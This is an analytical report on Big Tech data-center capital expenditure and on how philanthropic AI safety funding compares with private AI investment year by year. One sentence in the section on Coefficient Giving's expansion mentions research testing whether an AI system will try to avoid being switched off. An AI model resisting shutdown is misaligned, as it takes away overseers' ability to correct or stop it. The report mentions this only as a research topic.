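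## Data center spending in company accounts

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $416 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, more than the $344.7 billion the AI Index counts as private AI investment that year. The capital expenditure figure comes from company accounts, which are audited annually, so it is more reliable than a total from a deal database. But the accounts don't separate spending on AI from spending on everything else these companies build.

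### What the accounts record

Capital expenditure appears in a company's cash flow statement as purchases of property and equipment, in the year the company pays. When calculating profit, the company instead spreads the cost over the years it expects the asset to last, which is called depreciation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 but recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation. Shortening an asset's expected life raises the depreciation recorded each year. In 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing quickly, which added $1.4 billion to its recorded costs without changing what it paid for servers (Amazon, 2026).

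Ernst & Young audits both companies by testing samples of the evidence behind their accounts, and it concluded that both sets of accounts were fair "in all material respects". An audit can confirm roughly how much cash the companies spent on property and equipment, but not how much of that was for AI, because the companies don't report such a figure. Meta's property note, republished in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, has one line for all "servers and network assets", whether they are used to select advertisements or train chatbots. The original cost of these assets rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025.

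Some of the spending has little to do with data centers. Alphabet's total includes offices, Microsoft's includes computers for its sales and administrative staff, and Amazon's includes warehouses and a network of communications satellites.

Leases make the companies' spending harder to compare. Under a finance lease, a company takes on most of the cost and use of an asset, so its accounts treat the lease much like a purchase with borrowed money. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Figures for cash purchases include neither type of lease. According to Epoch AI, which builds a dataset from the companies' filings, Microsoft's own definition of capital expenditure also includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta adds only its finance lease repayments, and Alphabet reports cash purchases alone.

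### The four companies from 2023 to 2025

*Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review on the technology blog Platformonomics, counts both cash purchases and finance leases as capital spending and converts Microsoft's figures to calendar years. The table uses the same method and gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53.4 | 83.9 | 134.7 |
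| Microsoft | 41.3 | 75.6 | 118.0 |
| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Meta | 28.0 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 |

The Amazon and Alphabet figures come from the companies' filings, and Meta's last two figures come from its 2025 results (Meta, 2026). Meta's 2023 figure and Microsoft's 2023 and 2024 figures are estimates calculated back from growth rates given by Platformonomics, so they could be off by a few hundred million dollars.

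Spending by the four companies grew 2.7-fold in two years, compared with 3.3-fold for private investment in the AI Index and 2.1-fold for venture capital in the OECD's data. Epoch AI estimates that spending by the four companies and Oracle grew 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%.

Microsoft's figures need the most adjustment. Its annual report, *Form 10-K*, covers a fiscal year that ends on June 30, and its cash purchases for fiscal 2025 were $64.6 billion. Using that figure for calendar 2025 would understate Microsoft's spending by $53 billion, or 45%. About $29 billion of that gap is finance leases. Most of the rest is because fiscal 2025 includes the second half of 2024 instead of the second half of 2025, when spending was higher.

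Even for a company with an ordinary calendar year, there are several correct answers. Amazon's accounts support four for 2025.

| Amazon in 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $128.3 billion | Cash purchases, minus money from equipment sales and suppliers' incentives |
| $131.8 billion | Cash purchases |
| $134.7 billion | Cash purchases plus new finance leases |
| $142.4 billion | Net additions, including equipment Amazon had not yet paid for |

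The largest figure is 11% above the smallest. Leaving out finance leases lowers the four companies' combined 2025 total from $416 billion to about $382 billion. Either total can be used to compare spending over time, as long as it is calculated the same way for every year.

Both totals exclude operating leases and much of Hyperion, a $27 billion group of data centers in Louisiana that Meta plans to use. A separate company, in which Meta holds only a 20% stake, owns the project. According to Platformonomics, Meta will record its payments for using the site as running costs, so they won't appear in its capital expenditure. If more companies finance data centers this way, their reported capital expenditure will grow more slowly than their computing capacity.

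### Did Google spend more than $150 billion?

Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 was $91.447 billion for the whole group, including Google, according to its audited cash flow statement. Fortune (2026) gives the same amount, rounded to $91.4 billion. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index states that Google reported more than $150 billion, which is at least 64% too high.

The error probably comes from a forecast or a misread chart. The chart beside the claim is credited to Citi Research, and its axis runs to 2026, a year in which Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. Alphabet spent $27.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $112 billion at an annual rate, so a late surge that year can't explain the number.

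Using $150 billion for Alphabet would raise the four-company total for 2025 by 14%, making any ratio of safety funding to that total too low. It would also make Alphabet's spending appear to have almost tripled in a year, when it grew by 74%.

The AI Index also ranks Google and Amazon as the two biggest spenders. That is narrowly correct for cash purchases alone, because Alphabet spent about $91 billion and Microsoft about $89 billion. With finance leases included, Microsoft was well ahead of Alphabet.

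### The years before 2023

The yearly figures above start in 2023, but Platformonomics puts the four companies' total spending from 2001 to 2025 at about $1.6 trillion. Subtracting the $822 billion they spent from 2023 to 2025 leaves roughly $780 billion for 2001 to 2022, so they spent about as much in the last three years as in the previous 22.

Little of the earlier spending can be linked to AI. Search and YouTube had made Google the biggest spender of the four before the AI boom, and a growing cloud business needs ordinary servers for storage and databases whether or not its customers use AI. Capital expenditure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, fell gradually as a share of revenue from 2015 to 2023, whereas heavy spending on a new technology would more likely have raised it.

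Some of the money paid for AI. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that the company had followed an "AI-first" strategy and worked on its own AI chips for more than a decade. But the accounts don't show what those chips cost. Dividing safety funding by total capital expenditure in a year such as 2016 would mostly compare it with the cost of search engines, online shopping and web hosting.

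Even 2023 is a doubtful starting point for AI spending. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but AWS and Meta cut capital expenditure in 2023, and Alphabet's barely changed. Platformonomics attributes Alphabet's delay to the time it takes to plan and build data centers. Microsoft, which had a partnership with OpenAI, raised its spending by 45% in 2023.

### How much of the money is for AI

None of the four companies publishes the share of its spending that goes to AI, and Epoch AI, which tracks their filings closely, doesn't estimate it. The best evidence about what the companies buy comes from Amazon and Alphabet.

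Amazon's *Segment Information* shows how much of its new property and equipment went to AWS.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions for AWS | $24.8 billion | $53.3 billion | $96.5 billion |
| Share of all Amazon's additions | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| AWS additions as a share of AWS revenue | 27% | 50% | 75% |

Platformonomics gives AWS a slightly higher share in 2025, 72%, because it divides the AWS additions, which include equipment Amazon hasn't paid for, by a company total that excludes such equipment. The 68% figure treats this equipment the same way in both numbers. It isn't a measure of AI's share, because AWS sells many other services. The other 32% includes servers as well as warehouses, because Amazon's shops also use servers and the company divides its technology costs among its businesses according to use.

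Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the "vast majority" of the company's $91.4 billion in capital spending went into technical infrastructure, with about 60% of that going to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Alphabet therefore spent at most about $55 billion on servers. The same infrastructure supports search, advertising, cloud customers and Google DeepMind's research, and Alphabet doesn't disclose how much each one uses.

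MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25* estimates that 61% of large web companies' capital expenditure in the year to June 2025 went to technical infrastructure, up from 55% a year earlier. This is not a measure of AI spending, because it includes computing equipment, power, cooling and networks for any purpose. It also covers more companies than the big four, which made up 73% of spending in the second quarter. MTN probably excludes land and buildings from technical infrastructure, whereas Alphabet includes them when it says that the "vast majority" of its spending is technical.

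Growth in spending gives a rough estimate of the AI share. If the four companies would otherwise have kept spending $155 billion a year, as they did in 2023, and everything above that was for AI, then AI would account for $96 billion in 2024, or 38% of the total, and $261 billion in 2025, or 63%. Amazon attributes the growth in its purchases primarily to AI, which gives this assumption some support.

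The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, which would make the true share higher, but ordinary cloud services were also growing, which would make it lower. If non-AI spending had risen by 10% a year, the AI share in 2025 would be 55%. Counting everything except Amazon's spending outside AWS as AI gives about $373 billion, or 90%.

Even if the AI share could be anywhere from 55% to 90%, total capital expenditure in 2025 was probably less than twice the spending on AI. No comparable limit exists for 2023. If the AI share has risen since then, AI spending has grown faster than total capital expenditure, and a ratio based on the total will make safety funding appear to have kept up with AI spending better than it did.

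### Following a dollar through three sets of figures

The four companies' capital expenditure and private AI investment add up to $761 billion for 2025, but the rent that AI companies pay cloud providers can be counted twice.

Suppose investors put $100 million into an AI company. The company pays $40 million in salaries and $60 million to rent a cloud provider's servers. The provider spends $10 million of that on electricity and other running costs, and $50 million on a new data center. A deal database records $100 million of private investment, and the provider's accounts record $50 million of capital expenditure. Adding the two gives $150 million, but counts $50 million of the investors' money twice.

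Usually, a provider builds the data center first, with its own cash or borrowed money, and collects rent over the following years. No single dollar then passes through all three companies in order, but the figures still overlap, because the provider's accounts record the cost of the data center and the investment figure includes the money that the AI company later uses to pay for it.

Renting AI computing power is common. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle and the big four owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

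Most of the $416 billion still came from other sources. The four companies' operations brought in about $580 billion of cash in 2025, after running costs, much of it from advertising, software and shopping. The largest plausible overlap would occur if all $143.2 billion of private investment in the AI Index's category for infrastructure, models, research and governance went on rent, and the cloud companies put all of it into data centers. The combined total would then fall from $761 billion to about $618 billion. The real overlap is probably much smaller, since AI companies also pay staff and keep some of what they raise for later years. There is no public figure for it, so any combined total requires a guess.

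Cloud companies also invest in their own customers. Amazon put $2.7 billion into Anthropic in 2025 by buying convertible notes, which it reports separately from capital expenditure. A deal database may count this as private investment, and if Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's servers, it returns to Amazon as revenue and can help pay for the next data center. Meta spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies in 2025, up from $11 million in 2024, and its capital expenditure figures also exclude those purchases.

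Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. The gain on Anthropic reflects a higher estimate of what Amazon's stake is worth, so it belongs in neither total.

### Announced plans and money spent

In January 2025 OpenAI, the investment company SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate Project at the White House. They planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centers by 2029. News reports usually give the higher figure, which is more than the big four's combined capital expenditure for 2025 but is the top of the range and covers about five years. Spread evenly, the plan comes to between $20 billion and $100 billion a year. The announcement doesn't show how much the partners actually spent in any year.

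Adding up announcements also causes double counting. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud services from Oracle over five years, including computing capacity for Stargate. Some of the same data centers may therefore be counted in both the $300 billion and Stargate's $500 billion. The contract begins in 2027, so none of its payments belong in a total for 2025. Similarly, the $40 billion that Google announced for data centers and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027 will appear in Alphabet's capital expenditure as the company spends it.

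Signed contracts are stronger evidence than announcements, but they also concern future spending. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, of which $113.0 billion was short-term. These include energy and content licenses as well as equipment. Alphabet had also signed $58.5 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun. Amazon's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $96.4 billion of such leases, with $5.8 billion due in the first year.

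Companies' spending plans for the coming year are more reliable than long-range announcements, because investors can soon check them. Goldman (2026) reported in April that the four companies planned to spend about $700 billion in 2026 and had spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter. To reach $700 billion, they would need to average about $190 billion in each remaining quarter. Amazon expected to spend $200 billion in 2026. Its net purchases were about $169 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, up from $103 billion in the previous 12 months. A comparison for 2025 should still use the $416 billion that the companies spent or financed through leases that year.

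## The ratio, year by year

In every count of known donors' money or known budgets, AI safety funding is between about 0.02% and 0.17% of private AI investment, excluding Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI. The ratio probably fell in 2024. In 2025, safety funding fell a little further relative to private investment but rose relative to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

### The combined table

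The private investment figures are the AI Index series given earlier. Capital expenditure covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The totals for 2023 to 2025 include finance leases, following Platformonomics.

For earlier years, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021) puts spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $73.5 billion in 2019 and almost $97 billion in 2020, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2022) gives just over $124 billion for 2021. The table adds Meta's purchases, which were $15.1 billion in both 2019 and 2020 and $18.6 billion in 2021. The Meta figures come from Finboard's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META) Cash flow*, which republishes company accounts.

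The 2015 total of $23.8 billion comes from Voronoi, a data graphics site. It fits the companies' accounts, though it would be weak evidence by itself because the same page confuses the companies' projected spending for 2025 with their combined spending since 2015. Finboard shows 2015 purchases of $9.9 billion for Alphabet (*Alphabet Inc*) and $4.6 billion for Amazon. With Meta's $2.5 billion, that leaves a plausible $6.8 billion for Microsoft. The total appears to exclude finance leases, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later totals.

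| Year | Count of safety funding | Safety funding | Private AI investment | Capital expenditure | Share of private investment | Share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Budgets outside companies | $2.58 million | $13.35 billion | $23.8 billion | 0.019% | 0.011% |
| 2016 | Budgets outside companies | $4.96 million | $17.13 billion | | 0.029% | |
| 2017 | Budgets outside companies (forecast) | $6.99 million to $8.40 million | $25.72 billion | | 0.027% to 0.033% | |
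| 2018 | | | $43.10 billion | | | |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours' estimate | $40 million | $58.18 billion | $88.6 billion | 0.069% | 0.045% |
| 2020 | Toby Ord's range | $10 million to $50 million | $73.79 billion | $112 billion | 0.014% to 0.068% | 0.009% to 0.045% |
| 2021 | Known gifts, without Buterin's to FLI | At least $43.5 million | $145.40 billion | $143 billion | At least 0.030% | At least 0.030% |
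| 2022 | | | $113.01 billion | | | |
| 2023 | Three main funders' grant lists | $80.3 million | $104.34 billion | $155 billion | 0.077% | 0.052% |
| 2024 | Three main funders' grant lists | $80.8 million | $151.48 billion | $251 billion | 0.053% | 0.032% |
| 2024 | The same lists, with SFF's missing grants | About $96 million | $151.48 billion | $251 billion | 0.063% | 0.038% |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving's own total | $168 million | $151.48 billion | $251 billion | 0.111% | 0.067% |
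| 2024 | All known funders | $227 million to $257 million | $151.48 billion | $251 billion | 0.150% to 0.170% | 0.090% to 0.102% |
| 2024 | Implied by climate giving | $450 million to $750 million | $151.48 billion | $251 billion | 0.30% to 0.50% | 0.18% to 0.30% |
| 2025 | Budgets of 11 US organizations (forecast) | $133 million | $344.66 billion | $416 billion | 0.039% | 0.032% |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving's own total | $351 million | $344.66 billion | $416 billion | 0.102% | 0.084% |
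| 2025 | All known funders | $470 million to $550 million | $344.66 billion | $416 billion | 0.136% to 0.160% | 0.113% to 0.132% |

Rows from different counts don't form a trend. Part of the jump from 2017 to 2019, for example, comes from counting donors' awards instead of recipients' budgets. Even the two rows for all known funders aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 count includes several donors that the 2024 count lacks.

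The safety cells for 2018 and 2022 are empty because the available figures don't add up to a total with a clear scope. Capital expenditure is missing for 2016 to 2018 because there is no matching figure for Microsoft. A chart from the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, gives $159 billion for 2022. It doesn't list the companies it covers, and its 2020 figure is $15 billion below the one in the table, so the two series shouldn't be joined.

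### 2015 to 2017

The ratio for 2016 has several defensible values. Sebastian Farquhar's count of AI safety budgets, republished by AI Impacts, came to $6.56 million including companies' own safety teams. That is 0.13% of the roughly $5 billion that CB Insights counted as investment in AI startups that year, 0.07% of Venture Scanner's $9.9 billion, and 0.04% of the AI Index's $17.13 billion. Leaving out the companies' safety teams, as the table does, lowers the range to between 0.03% and 0.10%.

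The ratio rose in 2016 whichever investment database is used. Farquhar's total doubled, while investment grew by about 60% in the CB Insights data that AI Impacts quotes and by 28% in the AI Index. The ratio therefore rose by about 25% using the CB Insights data and by 56% using the AI Index.

It is unclear whether the ratio rose or fell in 2017. Farquhar's lower forecast, $9.09 million, is 0.035% of the AI Index's figure for private investment, 8% below the 2016 ratio. His higher forecast, $10.5 million, is 0.041%, 7% above the 2016 ratio.

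Counting commitments instead of spending changes the ratios for these years much more. Adding all of Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the 2015 budgets raises the ratio from 0.02% to 0.09%. In 2017, Open Philanthropy's three-year grants to OpenAI and MIRI alone equaled 0.13% of private investment, more than four times the ratio based on all budgets outside companies. A graph of commitments would therefore have peaks in 2015 and 2017 that a graph of spending would lack.

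### 2019 to 2022

The 80,000 Hours estimate of $40 million for 2019 gives a ratio of about 0.07%. The estimate mostly averages awards over 2017 to 2019, so a fairer comparison divides it by average investment in those years, $42.3 billion, which gives 0.09%. Removing the OpenAI grant, worth about $10 million a year, brings the ratio back to 0.07%. That figure is therefore reasonable for the late 2010s, though not specifically for 2019.

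Ord's range for 2020 is too wide to show whether the ratio then rose or fell.

For 2021, adding what FLI spent that year raises the ratio from 0.03% to 0.04%. Adding Buterin's gift at its value when received raises it to 0.49%. With the higher figure, the ratio would fall by at least about two-thirds between 2021 and 2025, entirely because of that one donation.

For 2022, Open Philanthropy's database shows $62.1 million in technical grants, excluding those for evaluations and benchmarks, and the FTX Future Fund promised up to $32 million. Together these come to 0.08% of private investment, about the same as the share from the 2023 grant lists. But the total leaves out SFF's grants and all policy grants, and it includes FTX money that recipients never got or had to return.

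### 2023 to 2025

Based on the grant lists of Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF, philanthropic AI safety funding was about 0.08% of private AI investment in 2023 and 0.05% in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024, which includes security and field-building, was by itself 0.11% of private AI investment.

The highest figures for 2024, 0.3% to 0.5%, are the least reliable because they are based on Coefficient Giving's rough comparison with climate philanthropy. Adding up the funding from known funders gives only 0.15% to 0.17%.

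In 2025, Coefficient Giving's commitments alone were 0.10% of private AI investment. The total for all funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* was 0.16%, which falls to 0.14% if we use Coefficient Giving's own total and count only the AI part of SFF's grants. The 0.16% and 0.14% figures are before removing overlaps or adding FLI.

The 2025 budgets of the 11 US safety organizations in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) come to 0.039% of private investment. Farquhar tried to count every safety organization, and his forecast for 2017 comes to between 0.027% and 0.033% without the companies. The 2025 ratio is higher even though its count leaves out a large part of the field, which suggests that recipients' spending grew faster than private investment between 2017 and 2025. However, some of the 11 organizations may do policy work that Farquhar would have excluded.

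### Did the ratio fall after 2023?

A test of whether the ratio fell must compare two years whose figures cover the same funders and the same kinds of grants. For each such pair, the table shows how much giving grew and how the ratio changed.

| Count | Years | Growth in giving | Change against private investment | Change against capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three main funders' grant lists | 2023 to 2024 | 1% | −31% | −38% |
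| The same lists, with SFF's missing grants | 2023 to 2024 | 20% | −18% | −26% |
| Open Philanthropy's grant list alone | 2023 to 2024 | 38% | −5% | −15% |
| Coefficient Giving's own total | 2024 to 2025 | 109% | −8% | +26% |
| Its technical safety grants alone | 2024 to 2025 | 241% | +50% | +106% |
| Five funders | 2024 to 2025 | 93% | −15% | +17% |

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* shows that giving by the three main funders stayed at about $80 million in 2024. Private investment rose 45%, so on these figures the ratio fell by nearly a third. Including the SFF grants missing from the figures gives a better estimate, a fall of 18%.

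The fall could be smaller still, because Stephen McAleese's count probably misses some of Open Philanthropy's late 2024 grants. For Open Philanthropy alone, another $3.2 million in grants would have kept the ratio level. The three funders together would have needed about $21 million more, even after the SFF correction. Late grants could account for some of that.

The best test for 2025 uses Coefficient Giving's commitments, which it reports on the same basis for 2024 and 2025. They grew 2.09-fold while private investment grew 2.28-fold, which lowered the ratio from 0.111% to 0.102%. The ratio would have stayed level if commitments had reached $382 million, $31 million more than the actual total. Some single grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2026 were more than twice that $31 million gap, so making one large award a few months earlier could have prevented the fall.

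The row for five funders adds SFF, the LTFF, FLI and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to Coefficient Giving. Their combined total rose from about $227 million to $440 million. The ratio fell more than it did for Coefficient Giving alone because SFF's safety giving was almost flat. Some of the smaller funders' figures are guesses or averages, so this test is weaker than it looks.

In 2025, the ratio of Coefficient Giving's technical research funding to private AI investment rose by half, while the ratio for the rest of its AI funding fell by 30%.

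### Capital expenditure gives a different answer for 2025

Capital expenditure by the four companies rose 62% in 2024, faster than private investment, so every ratio for that year fell further when measured against capital expenditure. In 2025 capital expenditure rose 66%, much less than private investment, and Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from 0.067% of capital expenditure to 0.084%.

The ratio rises however one defines capital expenditure. In Vanguard's series, spending rose 73%, from $241 billion to $416 billion, which would still mean a 21% rise in the ratio. Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* adds Oracle and gives a 2025 total of $448 billion, which lowers that year's ratio from 0.084% to 0.078%. Projections are a worse choice, because Voronoi's 2025 projection of $315 billion for the four companies was about $100 billion below what they spent including finance leases.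 Using it would give a ratio of 0.11%, about a third too high.

The share of the spending that was for AI matters more. If AI accounted for only the growth in spending since 2023, Coefficient Giving's commitments fell from 0.175% of AI spending in 2024 to 0.134% in 2025. The ratio would have dropped by 23% instead of rising by 26%.

That assumption is extreme. If other spending stayed at its 2023 level, the ratio fell in 2025 only if AI accounted for less than about $55 billion, or a little over a third, of the $155 billion the companies spent in 2023. The true share is unknown, so safety giving may not have grown faster than spending on AI data centers.

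### From 2023 to 2025 in one step

If the rough estimate of $122 million for Coefficient Giving's wider total in 2023 is right, its commitments grew 2.9-fold in two years.

| Compared with | Growth, 2023 to 2025 | Ratio in 2023 | Ratio in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, AI Index | 3.3-fold | 0.117% | 0.102% | −13% |
| Venture capital, OECD | 2.1-fold | 0.099% | 0.136% | +37% |
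| Capital expenditure, four companies | 2.7-fold | 0.079% | 0.084% | +7% |

Whether the ratio fell or rose therefore depends on the database used. The rise against the OECD's figures is less sensitive to the 2023 estimate than the fall against the AI Index's. The ratio would have fallen against the OECD's figures only if Coefficient Giving had committed more than $168 million in 2023, as much as it did in 2024. The fall against the AI Index's figures disappears if it committed less than $106 million in 2023, only 13% below the estimate.

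The ratio of philanthropic funding to capital expenditure barely changed. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that spending by the four companies and Oracle has grown 70% a year since early 2023. That is 2.9-fold over two years, the same as the estimated growth in Coefficient Giving's commitments.

The ratio does not fall steeply in any of these comparisons. A 13% drop over two years is smaller than the uncertainty in either of the sums used to calculate the ratio.

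### Which choice matters most

The table shows how far each choice can move the ratio for a single year while everything else stays the same.

| Choice | Year | Lower ratio | Higher ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of safety funding: three grant lists or all known funders | 2024 | 0.053% | 0.170% | 3.2-fold |
| Scope of safety funding: three grant lists or the climate comparison | 2024 | 0.053% | 0.50% | 9.3-fold |
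| Database: AI Index or CB Insights | 2016 | 0.038% | 0.131% | 3.4-fold |
| Database: AI Index or Crunchbase | 2025 | 0.102% | 0.174% | 1.7-fold |
| Timing: spending or commitment | 2015 | 0.019% | 0.094% | 4.9-fold |
| Timing: over two years or all at once | 2025 | 0.075% | 0.102% | 1.4-fold |

The ratio for recent years depends most on what is counted, even without the doubtful climate comparison. In the early years, it depends most on when gifts are counted, because a single gift could be several times as large as everything safety organizations spent in a year.

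The timing example for 2025 assumes that recipients spend half of each Coefficient Giving grant in the year it is awarded and half the following year. Under that assumption, they spent about $145 million in 2024 and $260 million in 2025, and the ratio fell by 21% instead of 8%. Because giving was growing quickly, counting part of each year's grants in the following year lowers the ratio and makes it fall faster.

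The actual effect in 2025 depends on the length of the grants, which Coefficient Giving's totals don't show, but it was probably smaller than it will be in 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes biosecurity, were made in 2026. Some of the largest cover two or three years, so a 2026 ratio based on commitments would be especially hard to compare with earlier ones.

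The choice of investment database affects the level of the ratio less in 2025 than in 2016, but it still affects the trend, as the OECD comparison shows. The choice of market segment also affects the trend. Stanford HAI reports that private investment in generative AI grew by more than 200% in 2025, so the ratio of Coefficient Giving's commitments to that investment fell by at least 30%. The ratio to the broader total of corporate AI investment fell by 9%, almost the same as the ratio to all private AI investment.

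Mixing editions of the AI Index has a smaller effect. With the investment figure first published for each year, the three funders' ratio falls by 36% in 2024 instead of 31%.

Using counts with different scopes for different years can create a misleading trend. If the 2024 figure comes from the three grant lists and the 2025 figure covers all known funders, the ratio appears to rise from 0.05% to about 0.15%. If the 2024 figure comes from the climate comparison and the 2025 figure is Coefficient Giving's own total, the ratio appears to fall by 66% to 79%. Coefficient Giving's commitments, measured the same way in both years, fell by 8% relative to private investment.

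## Why the ratio moved and what it says about neglect

The ratio of AI safety funding to private AI investment fell in 2024 mainly because giving grew slowly, and in 2025 because investment grew unusually fast. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025. If investment had grown by 45% that year, as it did in 2024, the ratio based on those commitments would have risen by about 45% instead of falling by 8%.

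### Why giving grew slowly in 2024

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a donor that had promised up to $32 million to AI safety that year. This lowered the level of giving, but it can't directly explain the fall in 2024, because FTX gave nothing in 2023 or 2024. If it had given $32 million in each year, the three main funders and FTX together would have given about 0.11% of private investment in 2023 and 0.08% in 2024, which is still a fall of about a fifth.

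Losing FTX also left the field more dependent on Good Ventures. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding, and that the groups it supports often get 80% of their money from it. Todd had just helped assess applications for SFF, so he had seen which groups were short of money.

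According to Todd, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high school students, and the "rationality" community around the discussion site LessWrong, which includes MIRI. It had also stopped funding work on questions that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Todd guessed that these groups, and others that Good Ventures wasn't fully funding, had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in SFF's round.

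These exits hurt particular organizations but were too small to explain most of the fall in the ratio. Good Ventures put them at under 5% of its yearly grantmaking and under 10% of any one focus area. Ten percent of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, as McAleese counted them, would be about $7 million, but the three main funders would have had to give about $21 million more in 2024 to keep the ratio constant. Some of the affected groups were probably funded through the capacity-building program, which his count leaves out. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to some of this work again, including research on AI sentience.

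Dependence on one donor can also keep grantees from accepting money that the donor is willing to give. According to Coefficient Giving, many grantees want less than half of their income to come from a single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. The problem is worst in policy work, where a European think tank may lose influence if its funding is visibly American.

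Open Philanthropy's slow expansion of technical safety grants probably mattered more than the exits. Berger says the expansion was slow because the organization had trouble hiring qualified senior staff and was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. The head of the technical program moved to other work in 2024, and her successor took over late that year, after a failed search for a senior outside expert. Berger thinks the organization was also slow to notice that progress in AI was making technical research more useful.

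The delay had a large effect on the ratio. If Open Philanthropy had made its 2025 volume of technical grants a year earlier, it would have committed about $279 million in 2024 instead of $168 million, or 0.18% of private investment instead of 0.11%.

The field was most likely shorter of staff to evaluate grants than of money or good projects, and good technical projects were probably scarcer than good projects in the field as a whole. Todd's account suggests that good projects went without money. SFF planned to distribute $5 million to $15 million in its 2024 round but gave more than $19 million, and it still published a list of groups that would have received more if it had another $5 million or $10 million. Good Ventures had money, but Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to investigate enough grants. Open Philanthropy was also disappointed with past results and didn't consider every available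 technical project worth funding.

### Why Coefficient Giving expanded

By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had changed its view of technical research. More capable models let researchers test predictions that had been theoretical, such as whether a system will try to avoid being switched off. Coefficient Giving wrote in its CEO's letter that the main limits on technical progress had shifted from a lack of useful research approaches to a lack of funding and talent. It invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical grants and simplified its approval process, and its technical giving more than tripled in 2025.

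Two further reasons applied in 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff now expected transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, which makes starting research early more valuable. They also expected many new donors, and wanted organizations to grow before the new money arrived because hiring and planning take time.

Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Staff time is still the main limit, and some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

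Part of the new money pays for higher costs. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries competitive with those at companies. If each researcher costs more, doubling grants buys less than twice as much research.

### Why investment grew faster

Total private AI investment fell by 8% in 2023 and didn't grow until 2024. Some large deals did come soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as Microsoft's agreement in 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. But the delay in total investment doesn't quite fit the obvious explanation for its growth, which is that ChatGPT showed how many people would use and pay for AI.

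Revenue may have persuaded investors who were unsure at first. *A personal letter on transformative AI*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) at $9 billion in December 2025 and, in a later note, at a reported $45 billion by mid-May 2026. The jump to $45 billion came too late to cause the investment of 2025, but investors were expecting that kind of growth.

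Computing costs also pushed investment up. AI companies often have to pay for the computing power they rent before they earn revenue from it. This helps explain why 28 deals of more than $1 billion each made up roughly half of private investment in 2025. The effect of computing costs is hard to separate from the effect of demand, since a company with more customers also needs more computing power.

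Investment can respond to good news much faster than giving can. Thousands of investors can put money into AI when they expect a profit, and a company can spend a billion dollars on computing with a single contract. Most safety grants depend on a few donors and their staff, who have to find people who can do the work.

### AI fortunes as a source of safety funding

Until 2025 most of the money for AI safety came from older fortunes, especially the one Moskovitz made at Facebook. That is beginning to change. Seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates how much money these sources hold.

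| Source | How Ransohoff estimated it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, valued at $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in Anthropic, valued at $900 billion | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | A cautious update of an older estimate | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

If the donors spend 10% of this a year, they will give about $37 billion annually. Berger gave a similar figure, roughly $40 billion, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He was working from Ransohoff's model, so his figure isn't independent evidence, and it assumes that both companies go public.

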